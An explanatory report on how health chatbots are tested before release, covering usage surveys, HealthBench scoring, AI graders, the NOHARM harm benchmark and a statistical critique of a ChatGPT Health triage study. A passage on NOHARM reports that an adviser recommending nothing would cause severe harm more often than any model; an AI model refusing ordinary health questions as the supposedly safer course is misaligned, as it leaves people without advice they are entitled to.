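# Testing Health Chatbots Before Public Release

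## What health chatbots do and how they can be tested

A health chatbot is a conversational AI system that members of the public use for health questions. Users write in ordinary language, and a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, composes the reply. Some of these systems are built for health and sometimes link to the user's medical records. Others are general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. When clinicians use language models, a professional reads the output before it affects a patient. Health chatbot users usually act on the reply themselves, and often have no way of telling whether it is right.

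Many people use chatbots for health questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Of all respondents, 25% said they used them to find out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT, including questions about healthier routines as well as symptoms.

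The 15% matter most for testing because someone who decides against an appointment has no doctor who may catch the chatbot's mistake. In a poll KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, ran in February and March, 58% of the adults who had used AI for physical health advice said they later followed up with a doctor. Skipping the doctor is often the right decision, since many complaints pass without treatment. But some people turn to a chatbot because they have trouble seeing a doctor, and its answer may be the only advice they get. About one in five of those who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and nearly as many gave the lack of a regular provider or an available appointment.

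User satisfaction is a poor substitute for testing. About 95% of the health users in the Pew survey called the information at least somewhat helpful, but a person who follows bad advice and recovers anyway may still be satisfied with it.

OpenAI's experience suggests that general chatbots need testing as well as products built for health. In early 2026 it opened ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health conversations, to a limited group. More than 70% of the health-related conversations among people with access still took place outside that space, so a test confined to it would have missed most of them. For example, an allergy came up while people were planning meals. In July the company ended the separation and let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission.

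### What counts as a release

A chatbot can keep its name while the model underneath changes, unlike a drug, which keeps the same molecule after approval. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists two models for users of the free service, GPT-5.3 Instant from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant from May. A person who asked about the same symptom in April and again in June could easily have used two different models.

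A release is best understood as any point at which the public starts to receive replies from a new system, or from one that has changed in a way that could alter its advice. The change could be a new model, new standing instructions or a new source of data, such as medical records. A test result applies to the version tested and may not hold for the next one. Companies release new versions so often that only quick tests can check whether it does.

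OpenAI says physicians "extensively tested" its health features before the July launch, but the announcement gives no figures from that testing. The company also uses automated monitors to scan live conversations, and over two months the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71%. Without a starting rate, that figure doesn't show how common the problems were or are. The measure covers only possible factual errors, and a factually correct reply can still advise rest to someone who needs an ambulance. Monitoring also detects problems only after people have received the advice.

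### From first message to decision

In an invented case, a woman of fifty is carrying shopping upstairs when she gets a violent headache. It reaches full force within a minute, and her neck feels stiff. Doctors treat a headache that starts this way as an emergency because bleeding around the brain can cause it. The case is hard because most bad headaches are not emergencies.

The first thing that can go wrong when someone consults a health chatbot is what the person tells it. For example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has a terrible headache and has taken two ibuprofen, and asks if she can take more. What she says is true, but she doesn't mention how quickly the pain came on, which is the deciding detail, because she doesn't know that it matters.

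The second is what the model infers. From her message alone, a migraine or a tension headache is a reasonable guess. A good clinician would ask when the pain started and how quickly it built up. The chatbot may ask too, or it may only answer the question about ibuprofen. Even if it has all the facts, it may give some too much or too little weight.

The chatbot also recommends a course of action, called the disposition, such as self-care at home, a routine appointment or an ambulance. The disposition can conflict with the chatbot's inference about what is wrong. For example, a reply might recommend rest and fluids in its first paragraph, then name bleeding as a possibility in its fifth.

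The last step is what the person understands and does. She may stop reading after the first paragraph, take "urgent" to mean tomorrow morning, or decide that the emergency department costs too much. She may also ignore a reassuring reply because her husband thinks she looks ill and drives her to the hospital. There is little evidence on how often people act on such advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information; 30 of the 63 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites. With only 63 people, these numbers are rough, but they are enough to show that testers can't assume people follow the advice they receive.

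A test of a single link can overstate how often the whole chain works. If each of the four links holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold together only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice, the links are not independent. A model that asks the right question can make up for an incomplete first message, and a worried husband can make up for bad advice. Failures can also compound, as when a vague message draws a vague reply. It is therefore hard to predict from the separate links whether the true rate is higher or lower than the multiplied estimate.

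A patient's use of a chatbot does not always end with one decision. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients who kept diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks. They treat seeking care as a series of stages, from judging symptoms through the consultation to treatment and follow-up. Most tests cover only one part of this series, usually the beginning.

### The kinds of test

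Much of the testing concerns acuity, which is how urgently a condition needs care. Triage is the sorting of cases by acuity to decide how soon and where each should get care. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than a case needs, such as telling the woman with the sudden headache to lie down. Over-triage is recommending more urgent care than a case needs, such as sending a man with an ordinary tension headache to the emergency department. Under-triage can kill, while over-triage costs money, causes worry and takes up space in emergency departments. Testers have to report both, because a chatbot could avoid all under-triage by sending everybody to hospital.

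Exam questions are the simplest test. The question gives the woman's age, the sudden onset and the stiff neck, and asks for the most likely diagnosis as one of four lettered options. Marking is fast and leaves little room for dispute. But the person who wrote the question has already picked out the facts that matter, which the woman had trouble doing, and the answer format (the form the response must take) leaves out any advice she might misread.

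Graded conversations come closer to real use. The model receives a message, or several turns of an exchange, and writes the next reply in free text. Graders score the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that case, such as whether it asks how quickly a patient's pain began. They can give credit for a good question, but nobody answers it, so the test can't show how the conversation would have continued.

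A vignette is a written description of a patient's situation, used as a test case. Triage vignettes ask for a disposition, and testers compare the response with a reference answer that a panel of clinicians agreed on in advance. They judge under-triage and over-triage against that answer. Clinicians should agree easily about the woman on the stairs. For a headache that has lasted three days with a slight fever, one doctor may want to see the patient tomorrow and another may be content to wait. If a chatbot gives the same advice as the second doctor, whether that counts as an error depends partly on who was on the panel.

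Exam questions, graded conversations and triage vignettes are model-only benchmarks when they use a fixed set of cases and no human user takes part. Their main practical advantage is that testers can rerun them on each new version of a chatbot.

A health chatbot is consistent if it gives the same advice when someone repeats a question, rewords it, or changes a detail that should make no clinical difference. Testers need to ask a question more than once to check this, because a language model can give different replies to identical messages, and one correct answer does not guarantee that the next person will get the same advice. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a chatbot can give the same wrong advice every time.

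Testers can include conversation in a test without risk to anyone by using a simulated patient, a second language model instructed to play the patient. The instructions might include the sudden onset of symptoms and specify that the patient mentions it only if asked. Testers can run thousands of these conversations before release. Their value depends on whether the simulated patient omits and misunderstands the same things real people do.

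In a human-user trial, people use the chatbot and the experimenters measure what those people decide or what happens to them. Participants may act out a written scenario, as 1,298 people did in a trial run from Oxford. This kind of trial involves all four links, but healthy volunteers acting out a scenario are not frightened or in pain, and they can copy from its text.

In supervised tests, real patients enter their own symptoms while clinicians watch and can step in. *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, a paper on how testers enter cases, notes that clinical studies are often small and take place in health care settings, so their participants may not resemble the people who use such tools. Patients in a waiting room have already decided to seek care, while someone using a chatbot at home may still be deciding whether to.

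### What the earlier symptom checkers taught

Several of these methods are older than language models. Symptom checkers are websites and apps that suggest possible diagnoses or give triage advice based on a user's symptoms. Semigran, Linder and colleagues published the first systematic audit of them in 2015, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. They tested 23 symptom checkers on 45 vignettes, divided equally among emergencies, cases for a non-urgent visit and cases for self-care. The correct diagnosis was listed first in 34% of evaluations. Triage advice was correct in 57% of evaluations, and individual tools ranged from 33% to 78%. Accuracy was 80% for emergencies, 55% for non-urgent cases and 33% for self-care. The tools therefore under-triaged a fifth of the emergencies, since no category was more urgent, and over-triaged two thirds of the self-care cases, since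 no category was less urgent.

Three years later the British company Babylon Health made a bolder claim. Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018) compared its AI triage and diagnostic system with human doctors. According to MobiHealthNews' *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*, the test used 100 vignettes, with general practitioners acting as the patients, and the system scored 80% for accuracy while seven doctors scored between 64% and 94%. Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) replied in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter to The Lancet, that this was not convincing evidence that the system would do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse. One objection, according to Telecare Aware's *Is Babylon Health's AI on par with a human diagnostician*, was that only doctors had entered the data.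 The test had therefore skipped the first link described above. The letter called for better evaluation methods, with guidelines that could form the basis of regulation.

Later work gives more specific reasons not to rely on vignettes. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support*, note that many vignettes come from textbooks, and that clinicians usually write them when the diagnosis and test results are already known. When the tool asks for something the vignette leaves out, the person entering the case has to improvise, and a doctor improvises differently from a layperson. The mix of cases also distorts the score. Semigran and colleagues divided their cases equally among emergencies, non-urgent visits and self-care. In a hypothetical group of users where 5% had emergencies, 45% needed a non-urgent visit and 50% could look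 after themselves, the same tools, with the same accuracy on each type of case, would score about 45% overall instead of 57%.

Kopka and Feufel propose keeping the vignettes, but drawing them from real patients' cases in realistic proportions and having two panels of physicians settle the reference answers. They would also use vignettes only as a first test. A tool that did well on them would qualify for a study in which laypeople use it to make decisions, and a tool that did well there would qualify for clinical trials with real patients. A sequence like this, in which each test is closer to real use and a tool must pass one to reach the next, is called a staged evaluation.

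## HealthBench and other tests of the model alone

For years, researchers usually judged a language model's medical knowledge by its score on exam questions. The best-known set is MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the US.

Scores on the test rose until there was little room left for improvement. In September 2026, a model from OpenEvidence, a company that makes AI tools for clinicians, got the first perfect score, as Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026). A benchmark stops distinguishing between models well before scores reach 100%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the difference between 97% and 98% is ten answers, which badly written questions or lucky guesses could account for.

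A high exam score is also weak evidence of how a model will do on less tidy cases. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hager and colleagues in which models that did well on licensing exams did up to 15% worse on cases from real hospital records.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses 5,000 invented conversations instead of exam questions. The person asking may be a member of the public or a clinician. It has about 48,000 grading criteria, nearly ten per conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors worked on it, together covering 60 countries, 26 specialties and 49 languages.

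Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria that doctors wrote for it, with points for each. The points run from +10 for something the reply badly needs to −10 for something dangerous. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, does the grading. It decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the arithmetic:

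score for one conversation = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points on offer

Negative points count in the numerator but not the denominator, so a bad enough reply scores below zero. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reply with a negative score. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is falling after a bleed into a joint. The reply doesn't tell the clinician to call for help, so it misses 10 points and also takes a 10-point penalty. It earns 7 points for mentioning fluids. The maximum is 25 points, so the score is −3 ÷ 25, or −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that makes a medical assistant, raise each negative score to zero before averaging. This removes the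 difference between a useless reply and a harmful one, and it means their HealthBench figures aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's.

The conversations fall into seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking context, global health, health data tasks, fitting the language to the reader, responding under uncertainty, and depth of response. Emergency referrals bear most directly on whether someone seeks care in time. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 482 conversations in that theme. For 453 of them, a majority of the physicians chose the same category: 139 were emergencies, 134 were not, and 180 were conditional, meaning that the right advice depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. A good reply to a conditional case asks for the missing fact or explains what would make it an emergency.

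You et al. had five models sort these conversations into the three categories. Even the model with the most false alarms classified only 6 of the 134 non-emergencies as needing immediate emergency care. The models correctly identified between 62% and 86% of the conditional cases.

The models did far worse on CARE-Bench, a benchmark that reveals a patient's information in stages. At each stage the model picks one of four actions: ask for more information, or recommend self-care, a non-urgent visit or urgent care. Asking was the right action at 37 points in the test. The best model asked at ten of them, the others asked at four or fewer, and one never asked. The answer format strongly affected the results for one model, Jev, which had asked at only 3 of the 37 points. When You and colleagues gave it a separate yes-or-no question, whether there was enough information to recommend care, it correctly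 answered no at 36 of them. But it also answered no at more than half of the 98 points where there was enough information. The researchers had turned off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models may do better in normal use.

### One conversation, marked

Suppose the woman with the sudden headache writes that the worst pain of her life came on within seconds, that she has taken two ibuprofen, and that she wants to know if she can take more. The reply tells her to leave the ibuprofen for now and asks whether her neck is stiff. It suggests lying down in a dark room, and seeing a doctor tomorrow if the pain hasn't gone. Near the end it mentions bleeding around the brain as a rare cause. With an invented rubric, the marking might go like this:

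| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her in the first two sentences to call an ambulance or go to the emergency department now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Mentions that a headache like this can mean bleeding around the brain | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| Asks about other warning signs, such as a stiff neck | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Advises against more ibuprofen until a doctor has examined her | +5 | Yes | +5 |
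| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| Suggests that she can safely wait at home | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply earns 12 of 30 points, a score of 0.40. It does well on everything except the one thing the woman needs, and that failure could kill her. If the doctors had not thought to include the last criterion, the reply would have scored 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. A two-sentence reply telling her that this may be a bleed and that she must call an ambulance now would also score 0.67.

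In a similar example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis has a dropping oxygen level. The reply gets no points for emergency referral because it doesn't include one, but it gets full marks for relevance and scores 0.5 overall.

Averaging over thousands of conversations hides such failures further. The 139 clear emergencies in the referral theme are under 3% of HealthBench. If a model that averages 60 points out of 100 dropped to zero on all of them, its overall score would fall by only 1.7 points. A new model could score zero on these emergencies and still match its predecessor's overall score by gaining less than two points on everything else.

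One remedy is to report the worst errors separately from the average score. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) recommends a separate flag for any breach of a critical safety requirement, so that good marks elsewhere can't cancel it out. Developers who already run HealthBench could also publish its emergency-referral results on their own, at no extra cost.

Overall impressions are even less safe to rely on than averages of itemized points. In *CardioBench* (2026), a set of heart and circulation cases, an AI grader gave the models' emergency management plans an average overall mark of 86.8, but the plans contained only about 35% of the key points on the checklist. A plan could sound right and still leave out steps such as having a defibrillator ready.

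### Latest scores and successors

HealthBench has two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses criteria that several physicians agreed on. A newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, covers the ways clinicians use chatbots in their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores out of 100 on all four. OpenAI corrected the Astra scores on September 22, nearly three weeks after publication, because it had set up the first run incorrectly.

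| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

These scores include a correction for length. A long reply has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can gain points by writing more without giving better advice. On the main benchmark, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies.

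Differences in reply length make older results hard to compare with newer ones. In 2025 OpenAI reported 67.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning, 59.8 for o3 and 32.0 for GPT-4o, all without the length correction. Astra's uncorrected score is 56.9, ten points below GPT-5's. At OpenAI's rate, about 1,700 extra characters add ten points. Astra's replies average only 1,760 characters, so replies twice as long could account for the whole gap, and the lower score does not show that the advice got worse.

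OpenAI believes that HealthBench is nearing a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models. Doctors disagree about some criteria and the grader makes mistakes, so even an ideal reply would lose points, and past a certain level the remaining differences between scores are mostly chance. A score of 58 therefore doesn't mean that 42% of the advice is wrong. The Consensus version no longer separates the strongest models at all, much as happened with MedQA.

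OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress, since gains on it have better predicted gains on the company's unpublished tests. Scores on it still have room to rise. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, and replies written by physicians scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians' lower score may partly reflect style, because a doctor who writes briefly loses points for what the reply leaves out. The larger problem for testing health chatbots is that the questions come from clinicians, who already know which facts matter, so progress on the benchmark may not carry over to answering a frightened person who asks about ibuprofen.

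### How far to trust an AI grader

A full run of HealthBench needs about 48,000 verdicts, so a model does the marking. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, The Decoder reports.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, gave AI graders the harder task of deciding whether a reply leaves out something the patient needs to stay safe. They tested three models as graders, with marking schemes ranging from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question. One set of replies, called MedExpert, contained answers from five models to 108 questions on prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had marked what each answer omitted and how much harm that could do. The other set was 1,281 HealthBench conversations.

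The graders did little better than chance. DeLucia and colleagues measured how often a grader would rate a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the graders got between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies with such a grader, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all replies.

The grader and the clinician often reached the same verdict for different reasons. When both rated a reply incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician thought the reply should have warned against weights that could drop on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the grader marked it incomplete for not mentioning pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy.

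The HealthBench half of this evidence is weaker than it looks because its "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying the doctors' criteria to a sample answer. DeLucia and colleagues therefore set aside the results of 0.85 to 0.93 from graders that used those criteria. On MedExpert, where clinicians had judged the replies directly, no grader exceeded 0.56, even with a model-written checklist. Checking a reply against a doctor's list is easier than noticing what is missing, so these results don't refute OpenAI's finding. They do mean that HealthBench depends heavily on the doctors who wrote the lists, because the grader is unlikely to catch an omission they overlooked.

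The choice of grader also shifts the scores. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) identified the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, using an AI screen and then three clinicians who reviewed the results without seeing the AI's labels. They tested 20 models and had three graders from different companies mark every reply. The graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the most lenient scored them about 12 points out of 100 higher than the strictest, a larger gap than the one between the first and fifteenth models. Whether a model meets a pass mark such as "at least 60" can therefore depend on the grader, even when its rank barely changes.

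The top five models, from four different companies, were statistically tied at 61 to 63 points. Only 19 of the 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm, too few to conclude much about the most dangerous situations. Flathers and colleagues warn against reading the scores as evidence that any model is safe for mental health support or crisis response.

### Scoring harm instead of quality

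HealthBench awards points for good replies, so readers have to infer how much harm a model might do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that measures harm directly. Its 100 cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, with ten cases from each of ten specialties. Another 1,000 items are versions of these cases with changes that should not affect the advice.

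For each case, the researchers assembled a long list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to the emergency department. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as harm by omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as harm by commission. The harm counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians rated the omitted action 9 or the recommended action 1. For a simple urinary infection, the harmful actions would include prescribing opioids and sending the patient to the emergency department, so the scoring also penalizes over-triage.

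In the 2026 version of the paper, models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and a monitor for factual errors, like OpenAI's, would probably miss most of these.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. This had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. The result suggests that a chatbot is not necessarily made safe by having it refuse to answer, though the comparison assumes that the patient gets no other help.

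These percentages come from a chosen set of cases, and no patient followed the advice, so they are not rates of injury. The AI grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other, but it often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it. Doctors wrote the cases for specialists, and most were puzzling rather than urgent. A doctor may fill in the obvious gaps in an incomplete plan, but most patients can't, so the same omission could do more damage in a chatbot's reply to the public.

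### What these tests do well and what they leave out

The most obvious advantage of testing the model alone is its low cost. In a study by You and colleagues, five models each made 925 triage decisions within about eight minutes, at a price between 2 and 72 cents per thousand decisions. Tests that use an AI to grade written replies cost more, but still far less than recruiting patients. The results are also repeatable. When Flathers and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on HealthBench Hard, it scored 15.7 points, close to the 16 that OpenAI had published. No trial could recruit enough people to cover as many conditions and languages as HealthBench does.

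Together these qualities make it possible to test every update, which matters because newer models are not always better. On the mental health subset, the newest models from Anthropic and Moonshot scored clearly below their immediate predecessors, and OpenAI's scored marginally below. A company that ran the subset before release could investigate the cause of such a drop before the public used the model.

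A developer can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident. HealthBench has this weakness because its conversations and criteria are public. To avoid it, Wu and colleagues keep 70% of their cases private. When they made two models memorize the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those and much worse on the private ones.

A good benchmark tests what the model infers and what it recommends, the middle steps between a message and a decision. Raman and colleagues divide what such a benchmark misses into two groups. The first concerns the conversation itself, such as who wrote the message and whether the exchange continues. In HealthBench's conversations, as in exam questions, the writers decided which facts to include. Developers can narrow this gap by testing with messages from real users and longer exchanges.

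The second group concerns what happens after the reply, and better conversations can't fill that gap. The score treats the model's recommendation as the final decision, but the user makes that decision. Raman and colleagues propose a standard form, the BenchmarkCard, on which benchmark makers would declare such assumptions. Testing these assumptions requires human participants, as in the Oxford trial, which compared models' MedQA scores with the results people achieved using the same models.

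Wu and colleagues had 101 doctors write plans for the NOHARM cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. Doctors with AI help did better than those without it, but they scored below the leading models working alone and often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone.

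## The triage test of ChatGPT Health and its re-run

Unlike HealthBench and similar benchmarks, which test models, a study by a group of doctors in New York tested a product, ChatGPT Health, starting two days after its launch in January 2026. They reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, and the finding drew wide attention from the press and policymakers. The figure was based on two imaginary patients and a prompt that made the chatbot answer with a single letter.

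OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) reported that people could join a waitlist and that the product was meant to stop short of formal diagnoses. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI wrote that its work with physicians had shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is triage.

### How the test worked

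For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, for a total of 60 vignettes. The researchers produced 16 variants of each vignette by combining two options for each of four factors: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a friend or relative made a remark, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as lack of insurance. They entered every variant once, in a fresh conversation, and collected 960 replies between January 9 and 11.

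The chatbot had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). Three physicians independently set the reference answers using published guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.90, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. All three co-authored the study, and one of them had compiled the guidelines for each case. The physicians settled on a single correct level for half the vignettes, which Ramaswamy and colleagues call clear cases. For the other half, the edge cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

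The prompt began with a request for help, like a patient's message, and then gave exam-style instructions. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message and reply with an explanation of at most 150 words, one letter from A to D, and a confidence percentage. It had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

### Accuracy at each level

In the clear cases, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. The study's supplementary tables also separate vignettes with test results and examination findings from those without.

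| Reference answer | Vignettes | Correct, all replies | Correct, symptoms and history only | Correct, with findings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | 4.7% | 65.6% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 89.1% | 96.9% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 67.5% | 86.2% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 53.1% | 43.8% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model tends to choose levels near the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases are rare in its training data. Its errors at the bottom of the scale were mostly one level too cautious, and it sent none of the home-care patients to an emergency department.

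Adding the findings raised accuracy across the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, and most of the gain came from patients who could stay at home. One was a 24-year-old man with a sore throat and a slight fever. When the vignette included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count, the chatbot told him to stay at home in all 16 variants. Without those results, it told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of the 16, often for a strep test. This was scored as over-triage, though a cautious doctor might well have given the same advice. Few people at home have laboratory results, so the messages that gave only symptoms and history are closer to ordinary use. The chatbot gave the reference answer to only 3 of the 64 home-care messages of that kind.

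### Two patients behind the 52%

The four vignettes in the table's emergency row describe two patients. One is a 36-year-old man with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the fuller version, his peak flow, a measure of how fast he can breathe out, is 62% of his personal best, and the carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly high, a sign that his breathing may be starting to fail. The other is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who is very thirsty and mildly nauseated. His laboratory results point to early diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

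| Emergency vignette | Replies recommending less than emergency care |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the chatbot described his carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The other five errors involved the diabetic patient. The chatbot often recognized early or mild ketoacidosis in that case but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All five errors occurred when it had the laboratory results, perhaps because some other values, such as potassium, were normal.

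In late January, after a reviewer had asked about the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook cases: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies. With these replies included in the original set, the under-triage rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17%. Excluding the asthma patient as well would have lowered it to 5 of 160, or 3%.

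Other choices would have raised the figure. Twelve of the edge scenarios, including appendicitis and bleeding from the upper gut, had C or D as acceptable answers. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 72.7% of the time, and the scoring counted it as correct. If a stricter panel had classed all twelve as emergencies, under-triage across those twelve and the original two would have been about 70%. The published 52% depends heavily on which patients the researchers included and which scenarios the panel classed as emergencies.

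*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, says that the chatbot under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It mentions the good results on textbook emergencies, but not that the failures came from two scenarios.

### How much evidence 64 replies contain

Sixty-four replies sound like a reasonable sample, but sixteen replies about the same man with asthma are not sixteen separate tests of whether a chatbot recognizes emergencies. Once it has misjudged him in one variant, it will probably misjudge him in the next. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster, and they correct for it with the design effect:

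design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of replies ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of replies in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the replies within a cluster are. If they are no more alike than replies from different clusters, ρ is 0 and each reply counts as a separate observation. If they are identical, ρ is 1 and each cluster counts as a single observation.

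With each vignette as a cluster of 16 replies, the counts in the table above give a ρ of about 0.62. The design effect is then 1 + 15 × 0.62, or 10.3, so the 64 replies carry about as much information as six independent ones. The two versions of each patient also have a lot in common, and treating each patient as one cluster of 32 gives a ρ of about 0.67 and an effective sample of three. Estimates of ρ from so few clusters are rough, but even if ρ were 0.3, with 16 replies per cluster, the effective sample would be only about twelve.

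If all 64 replies had been independent, the 95% confidence interval around 51.6% would run from about 39% to 64%. With an effective sample of six, it runs from roughly 12% to 91%, which is so wide that it supports almost no conclusion about emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for clustering when they tested whether race, sex and the other variations changed the advice, but no statistical method can make up for emergencies that a study did not include.

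The perfect record on textbook emergencies has the same weakness. Suppose a chatbot either handles a scenario correctly or doesn't, and it handles all n randomly selected scenarios correctly. The highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 53% for four scenarios.

Repetition gives strong evidence about a single patient. Twenty-eight errors in 32 replies are very unlikely to be due to chance, so on those three days in January ChatGPT Health reliably gave the man with asthma advice that the panel considered dangerous. A developer who learned this before launch could have looked for the cause. But errors on one patient's case don't show that the chatbot would miss half of all emergencies.

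### Missed emergencies and needless visits

The study's error rates also say little about how many people would get bad advice, because that depends on who is asking. Take 10,000 people who each ask about a symptom, and suppose that 6,000 can stay at home, 3,000 need a doctor within weeks, 800 need one within 24 to 48 hours and 200 have an emergency. These shares are invented. With the study's error rates, the advice would turn out like this:

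| What they need | People | Advice not urgent enough | Advice too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 6,000 | – | 3,891 |
| Doctor within weeks | 3,000 | 188 | 23 |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 800 | 10 | 175 |
| Emergency department | 200 | 103 | – |

The chatbot would be right 56% of the time and make about 4,390 errors, of which only 103 would be missed emergencies. Fixing all 103 would raise overall accuracy by one percentage point. The developer could raise accuracy much more by having the chatbot reassure more people with sore throats.

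At the opposite extreme, sending everyone to hospital would cause 9,800 needless emergency visits in this population and be only 2% accurate. The same rule would look more accurate on a test with a larger share of emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 89% for six models, but 25 of its 50 vignettes were emergencies, so sending everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

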